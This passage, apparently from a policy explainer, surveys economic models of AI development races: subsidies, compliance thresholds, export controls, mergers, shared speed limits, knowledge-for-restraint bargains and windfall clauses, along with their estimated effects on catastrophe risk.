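Safety is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly results improve with more computing power. The most important number is θ, which sets how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance.

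Suppose α and β are both 0.5, as in one of the paper's illustrations. The second column below, derived from the two equations, shows how much more computing power a developer needs for the same level of safety if it uses ten times as much for performance.

| θ | Computing power needed for safety | Effect of cheaper computing on equal developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same | Safer |
| 1 | 10 times as much | No change |
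| 2 | 100 times as much | Less safe |

In the model, θ sets how quickly the cost of safety grows with the computing power a developer uses for performance. When θ is 0, safety is a fixed cost and weighs most on the smaller developer. When θ is 1, safety takes the same share of every developer's computing power, and when θ is 2, the larger developer has the heavier burden. Cheap computing makes equal developers safer only if θ is below 1. Nobody has measured θ for catastrophic risks, so we can't tell from the model which developers bear the heavier burden today.

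Jensen and colleagues study subsidies that make computing cheaper for one developer. A large enough subsidy brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because the rival can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the danger. The benefit of a large subsidy depends on developers caring about performance only as a way to win. AI companies earn more from better models even without a close rival, so a heavily subsidised company might keep pushing for performance.

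The better recipient of a moderate subsidy depends on θ and on who can cause a disaster. In one set of examples, one developer is twice as productive as the other and the subsidy halves the price of computing. If either developer can cause a disaster and θ is low, helping the less productive developer is safer, because a wider gap would lead that developer to cut corners. If θ is high, helping the more productive one is safer, but giving no subsidy may be safest. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more productive developer is the better of the two choices unless θ is below −1, where better performance makes safety much easier.

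Subsidising the more careful developer can also backfire. Suppose one developer thinks a disaster would be twice as bad as the other does. It is often safer to subsidise the less worried developer, because the subsidy reduces its need to cut corners. The more worried one stays fairly careful even when it is behind. But if the developers disagree about how hard safety is to achieve, subsidising the more careful one can be safer. This happens when one developer thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster.

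Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of numbers, but did not prove them mathematically. Developers in the model also cannot enter or leave the race, so the model cannot show whether a fixed cost would drive a small company out. A developer can also spend cheap computing power on performance instead of safety. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give a discount in return for a promised level of safety. Governments could also pay for the safety work directly. Small European companies asked the Commission for similar help, including subsidised assessments and practical toolkits.

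### What leaders pay for first

Leaders bear some costs that laggards can avoid or postpone. Because safety frameworks tie safeguards to capability, the leader usually needs each new safeguard first, before anyone has a tested method for handling the danger. If the leader spends 50 units developing a method and publishes it, a laggard might need to spend only 10 to apply it.

Lagging developers cannot reuse all of the leaders' safety work, because each company has to secure its own computers, monitor its own models and test whether published methods work on them. According to the FAR.AI talk, a new capability quickly becomes much cheaper to use after it first appears. This makes the capability cheaper to test for, but also puts it within reach of developers with no safety team.

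AI could also reduce the fixed costs. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will run evaluations, write transparency reports, watch for incidents and report them to regulators. A small company might then not need a large compliance department, although someone would still have to check the AI's work.

The law can also exempt small developers altogether. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a standard way to match duties to the companies that can bear them. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that the state's current law, SB 53, applies to developers that have trained or begun training a model using at least 10²⁶ FLOP, and places stricter duties on those with high revenue.

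Exemptions protect small companies better than they protect laggards. The laggards that matter most in models of AI races are close enough to overtake the leader, and they usually train very large AI models too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits for companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best. Chinese models are rarely further behind than that, so the proposal would cover most serious competitors if every country adopted it.

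Thresholds also give developers a reason to stay just below them. If crossing a $100 million limit added $5 million in costs, a developer might prefer a $99 million training run to a $101 million one. A developer could also distil its own large model into a smaller one and count only the cost of the smaller one. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes closing this loophole by counting everything the developer spent along the way. A lagging developer that distilled a rival's model could still stay below the threshold more easily, because the rival did most of the spending.

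### Do safety rules entrench incumbents?

Critics who suspect leading AI companies of using regulation to protect their position can point to the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airlines in 40 years, according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). The board could keep companies out of the market. Requiring a licence to train frontier models would give a regulator similar power, whereas a testing requirement lets in anyone who can pay for the tests and pass them.

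Others object mainly to who writes the rules. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. In October 2026, the press published a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. It would have let the government block only models that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, called the draft an attempt by Anthropic to write its own laws. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that it turned ideas the company had long advocated in public into legal language and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable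 and Troubling*, still considered the terms unacceptable.

These critics fear that an incumbent will write rules too weak to restrain it, not that the rules will be too expensive for its rivals. A weak law would cost a small developer little. Anthropic's draft is therefore evidence that a leading company tries to influence the law, but not that it uses compliance costs to keep competitors out.

Weak rules can also favour large companies. The Jacques Delors Centre argues that where foreign technology companies dominate a market, looser rules may entrench them further. It also considers official estimates of the savings from simplifying EU law one-sided, because they omit harms that could outweigh the savings.

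The argument that compliance costs entrench leading developers is weak at the frontier. The Future Society estimates €1.4 million for tests and documents, which would not deter a newcomer that can raise €2 billion to train a model. Chips and staff are far larger barriers. The argument is stronger for small companies that build products on other developers' models, if the same duties apply to them.

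The shift to larger suppliers after the GDPR may be a better warning. A hospital or bank that is liable for harm caused by an AI system it buys may choose a famous developer even when a smaller one has done equally good safety work. Independent audits could reduce this advantage by giving the smaller developer credible evidence to show customers, but only if it can afford the audit.

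## Would widening, narrowing or sharing the lead make the race safer?

Widening or narrowing the lead can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending mainly on how much the laggard minds losing and whether its weaker technology could still win. A speed limit that binds every developer improves safety more consistently across the models, but someone would have to enforce it. It is less clear that reducing the number of competitors would help, because two models by the same author give different results.

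### Helping the leader pull away

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so a policy that widens the lead makes the race safer. Chip export controls are the clearest real example. They leave the laggard with the models it already has but slow its later progress.

Widening the lead is dangerous while the laggard is still close, because a laggard that expects to fall behind has its best chance of winning now. If it is also very hostile to the leader and has a weaker system that might work, it may gamble on that system, as in the model of Stafford and colleagues. Export controls are therefore safer against a laggard that is already far behind than against one that is close.

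A wider lead can also make the leader less careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, with a hazard of 0.03, a leader at the safety threshold waits for the laggard only if the gap is at most 4.5 units. A policy that widened the gap from 4 units to 5 would therefore end the pause.

Rivals may also respond by trying harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too, so racing may not be in its own interest. A government might restrict a rival's chips to gain time for safety work, but the rival could easily see this as an attempt to win the race.

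### Helping the laggard catch up

The case for narrowing the gap is strongest when the laggard is desperate and capable. In Stafford and colleagues' model, such a laggard takes much smaller risks once it has caught up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down together only once they are level, which is another reason to help the laggard.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, helping the laggard catch up is the worst possible policy, because two equally capable developers give up all their precautions. Luck can weaken this effect.

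Giving the laggard the leader's technology adds another problem. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each deploy an AI system now or test it first. Deployment reveals whether a system is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one. A firm that deploys first gains a larger market share. Sometimes both firms deploy at once even though both would earn more by waiting.

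Deploying first is more likely to win customers from a rival when the two developers' systems are similar, because it does so only if both systems turn out to be safe. If each system has an even chance of being safe and the two are unrelated, both are safe a quarter of the time. If they are copies of each other, both are safe half the time, so deploying first is twice as likely to win customers from the rival.

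Similarity can also have the opposite effect. When tests reveal little, a firm may wait and let its rival find out whether their shared technology is dangerous. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry because the firms' joint profit would be higher if both deployed. But they find that when a disaster would do great harm to society, it is usually best if neither firm deploys early.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

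A leader can also share some knowledge without letting the laggard catch up. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the laggard stops pursuing the most powerful technology and the leader gives it other knowledge in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

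In the model, two states can pay for AI research in each period. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Ordinary discoveries are useful in themselves, and the states split the benefit of any discovery they both have. At an unknown point, one discovery will turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race.

Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the bargain ends for good and the states return to racing.

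The gaps that allow an escape from the race depend on how valuable ordinary discoveries are:

- **Low value:** any sufficiently large gap works. The laggard accepts the bargain or gives up without one.
- **Intermediate value:** the gap must be neither too small nor too large. This also requires frequent discoveries, a low chance that any one of them is transformative, and high stakes.
- **High value:** no gap works, because both states gain too much from breaking the bargain.

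In the main example, the bargain works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The laggard refuses at a gap of one because it has a good chance of winning, and the leader refuses at a gap of three or more.

The leader's refusal to share is harder to explain, since sharing could persuade a rival not to race and so avoid accidents. The following figures come from applying the model's rules to the example. Keeping one discovery to itself is worth about 8.6 to the leader. If the laggard is too far behind to win, racing leaves the leader only about 6.4 worse off than the bargain would, so it stops sharing. Sharing is worthwhile when the laggard is close enough to win the race. The laggard never gives up, however far behind it is, because a period of research gains it an expected 3.4 and loses it 1.25, including accidents.

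Higher stakes can therefore help. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the leader never accepts the bargain, although the laggard does at every capability gap.

To persuade a laggard to stop researching, sharing knowledge sometimes works better than offering money. If the leader pays the laggard to stop, the gap keeps growing until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to pay. A laggard that foresees this may never agree. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its promise. This deal can hold even if the leader cannot detect secret research, provided that transformative AI is far enough away or accidents would do enough harm.

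Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first negotiated a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Other countries, including several that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade, wanted something in return, and the final treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

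The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that sharing technology can encourage restraint. Security guarantees from allies also persuaded countries to do without nuclear weapons, and at least one historian rejects the idea that the treaty traded technology for restraint. Some studies find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. This problem may be worse with AI, because a model that is useful for ordinary programming can also help build a stronger model.

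The bargain also conflicts with tight export controls. Stafford and Trager count a decision not to restrict exports as a form of sharing, so a leader that withholds everything offers the laggard nothing in return for restraint. The leader could still bargain with the controls by offering to relax them. But if the controls had already pushed the laggard too far behind, the leader might no longer want the deal.

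### Reducing the number of competitors

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the main argument for having fewer competitors. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. If the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, total spending on speed rises, and so does the risk of catastrophe once a firm succeeds.

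An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows one way this can happen. Suppose firms have equal budgets, which they split between speed and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, and the probability that its AI works is the fraction of its budget spent on safety. A firm gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and nothing if it loses or causes a disaster. Two firms would each spend a third of their budgets on speed. If one of them raised this to 40 percent, its expected payoff would fall from 0.333 to 0.327. With a third firm also spending a third of its budget on speed, the same change would raise the payoff from 0.222 to 0.225. Each firm has a smaller chance of winning when there are three, so it has more to take from rivals and less to lose from a failure. Three firms would each end up spending 40 percent on speed, and five would each spend 44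 percent.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the number of firms also determines whether extra resources raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the number of firms above which they race despite a negative expected value. According to UChicago Harris (2026), extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each then has enough for both speed and safety. Limiting computing power could therefore make a small industry less safe. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

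Their co-author Mattias Polborn had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of developers. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) assumes that every developer has a product and decides how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the product more competitive but may cross an unknown line and cause a catastrophe for everyone. A single developer would be the most careful, but two are more dangerous than three or more, as long as no developer values winning more than it fears the catastrophe.

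The table applies Polborn's formula to the safest equilibrium, assuming the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe. The columns differ in how much a better product improves the chance of winning.

| Developers | Risk if product strength matters moderately | Risk if it matters a great deal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

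The disagreement is partly about what a developer loses in a disaster. In the invented example, it loses only its chance at the prize, which shrinks as competitors join. In Polborn's model, most of the loss does not depend on the prize. A disaster that would destroy a developer does so however many rivals it has, but with more rivals, a slightly stronger product is less likely to make it the winner. Polborn's result therefore applies better to disasters that threaten developers' lives than to those that threaten their profits.

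Which developers join or leave the race may matter more than how many there are. In Polborn's model, everyone ends up as reckless as the developer that most wants to win, because the others gain nothing by being more careful than it is. If a third developer joins the two in the first column and values victory three times as much as they do, the risk rises from 6.7 to 15 percent instead of falling to 6.1 percent. A merger would make the race safer if it removed this developer, but more dangerous if it removed a careful one.

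Mergers also change the gap. Suppose a leader has 10 units of computing power and two laggards have 6 and 5. If the laggards merge, they form a rival with 11. If the leader merges with either laggard, its lead widens. Both mergers leave two companies, so a competition authority that counted only companies would miss this difference.

Merging all Western projects into one would end the race between them but not the race with China. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* discusses how much China would speed up in response, and warns that a single project would concentrate power and might provoke larger and earlier attempts at theft. A public project could instead compete with private companies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve outcomes in some conditions, partly by encouraging its rivals to be more careful.

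### One rule for every lab

Gan's model shows how much a shared speed limit might achieve. Three equal labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to capability research. Taking an extra month usually reduces the danger because it leaves more time for safety research, but a lab accepts the delay only if the reduction is large enough.

Under a common rule, the labs accept a month's delay if it reduces the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is their monthly discount rate. A racing lab requires a reduction of

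3 × 0.25 + 2 × 7.5 × 0.5 = 8.25 points.

The first part is three times 0.25 because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The second part comes from the contest for the commercial prize, which is half of everything at stake. Each lab has two rivals to take the prize from, and 7.5 measures how much a month's head start helps. The contest therefore accounts for most of the pressure to race.

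| What the labs do | Share of computing power for capability research | Months to AI that surpasses top human experts | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so even a share of 0.06 percent would not amount to a complete stop. After 69 months, 0.06 percent of a lab's computing power would be more than everything it had at the start. If chip production grew more slowly, the same share would take much longer to reach that amount.

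The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions of Gan's scenario, while the 69 months is a result. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the common rule still cuts it to about 4 percent.

Restraint by one lab reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. By Gan's equations, this lengthens their development from 18 months to about 20. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. If one lab cuts its share only to 10 percent, the probability falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

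A voluntary promise by all three labs to slow down would not hold in Gan's model, because each lab could gain by speeding up again. But the labs in that model choose their speed once, so they cannot respond when another lab breaks its promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, and at intermediate levels of danger this keeps both of them pacing without a law. Gan's model is therefore more useful for estimating what a rule could achieve than for judging whether it has to be compulsory.

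Some people inside the labs have reached a similar view. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita points out that a company may support an industry-wide rule out of self-interest, because the rule removes the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

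The hardest parts of a common rule are coverage and enforcement. A rule that covers only American labs leaves Chinese labs free to continue, and a lab that secretly breaks the rule still improves its chance of winning. An agreement among competitors to slow research could also raise antitrust questions. Gan thinks the law can distinguish a safety standard from an agreement on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

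### What the Accord changes in Gan's model

Gan concludes that the White House Accord will not slow the race. Each lab can still choose its own speed, so a racing lab still requires the same 8.25-point reduction before it accepts a month's delay. Making the Accord's terms compulsory would not change this.

The audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. If they led every lab to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the labs would respond by putting all the rest into capability research, but the probability of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent.

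A fall of 21 percentage points is still slightly larger than the fall one lab achieves by almost stopping its research. But the Accord does not require labs to spend five times as much on safety, and Gan does not model how well the Accord's audits would work.

### Publishing every finding at once

Gan finds one other way to reach the pace of the common rule, which is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. All the labs would then work from the same frontier, so they would slow down because research would give none of them an advantage. Each lab's research would also move every other lab forward, so each would face all the danger that its own research added.

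In an ordinary open release, by contrast, a company usually publishes a model after finishing and using it, and keeps many of its methods private. In Gan's contest, a lab that publishes three months late keeps about 25 percent better odds against each rival, so part of the reason to race returns. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, an effect Gan leaves out.

Partial openness could combine the disadvantages of sharing and secrecy. Laggards would get closer to the leader and their systems would become more alike, which in Choi and colleagues' model increases the pressure to deploy first. The leader would still have private research to help it stay ahead. Sharing safety findings avoids much of this problem, though a technique that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful.

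### Where the models give opposite advice

Each real policy has support from one model and a warning from another:

| Policy | Reason for it | Reason against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | A secure lead leaves room for caution (Armstrong and colleagues) | A capable laggard may gamble before it falls too far behind (Stafford and colleagues) |
| Open release | Immediate sharing of everything removes the contest (Gan) | Similar systems increase the reward for deploying first (Choi and colleagues) |
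| Merger of three companies into two | Firms spend less on speed (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) | Two is the most dangerous number of rivals (Polborn) |
| Binding speed limit | It removes the gain from going faster than others (Gan) | The monitoring may show a laggard that it is about to lose (Tan) |

The policies also interfere with each other. Open release gives away much of the advantage that export controls protect. Export controls can make a speed limit easier for American companies to accept by giving the United States more time before China catches up. But the same controls may make China less willing to join the limit, and a limit that included China would be more valuable.

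Before choosing between these policies, a government would need to know whether the lagging developer could win with a weaker system and how much that developer would lose by coming second. Widening the gap is riskiest when the lagging developer has a promising system and little else to lose.

### Sharing the prize

Developers could instead share what the winner gains. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, an advance commitment to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If some of that money went to the losing developers, developers would have less reason to take risks to win.

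In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3 give a 40 percent risk of disaster. If the winner gives its rival a tenth of the value of its victory, winning is worth 0.9 instead of 1, and losing is worth 0.6 instead of 0.5. Enmity as a share of the value of winning then falls from 0.5 to about 0.33, which lowers the disaster risk to 10 percent.

In other models, too, a smaller prize lowers the risk. In Gan's model, halving the prize's share of what is at stake, with everything else fixed, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. In Polborn's, halving the value of victory cuts the risk with two developers from 6.7 to 3.5 percent. The bargain in Stafford and Trager's model is an exception, because the leader shares its knowledge only when it has a lot to lose.

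A promise to share the prize, such as a windfall clause, does not require anyone to measure the gap, but it works only if the developers believe it. The winner would have to pay after the race, when its rivals could no longer threaten to catch up. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader stops paying a laggard that is too far behind to pose that threat. A windfall clause would therefore need a court or government that could still enforce it against the winner.
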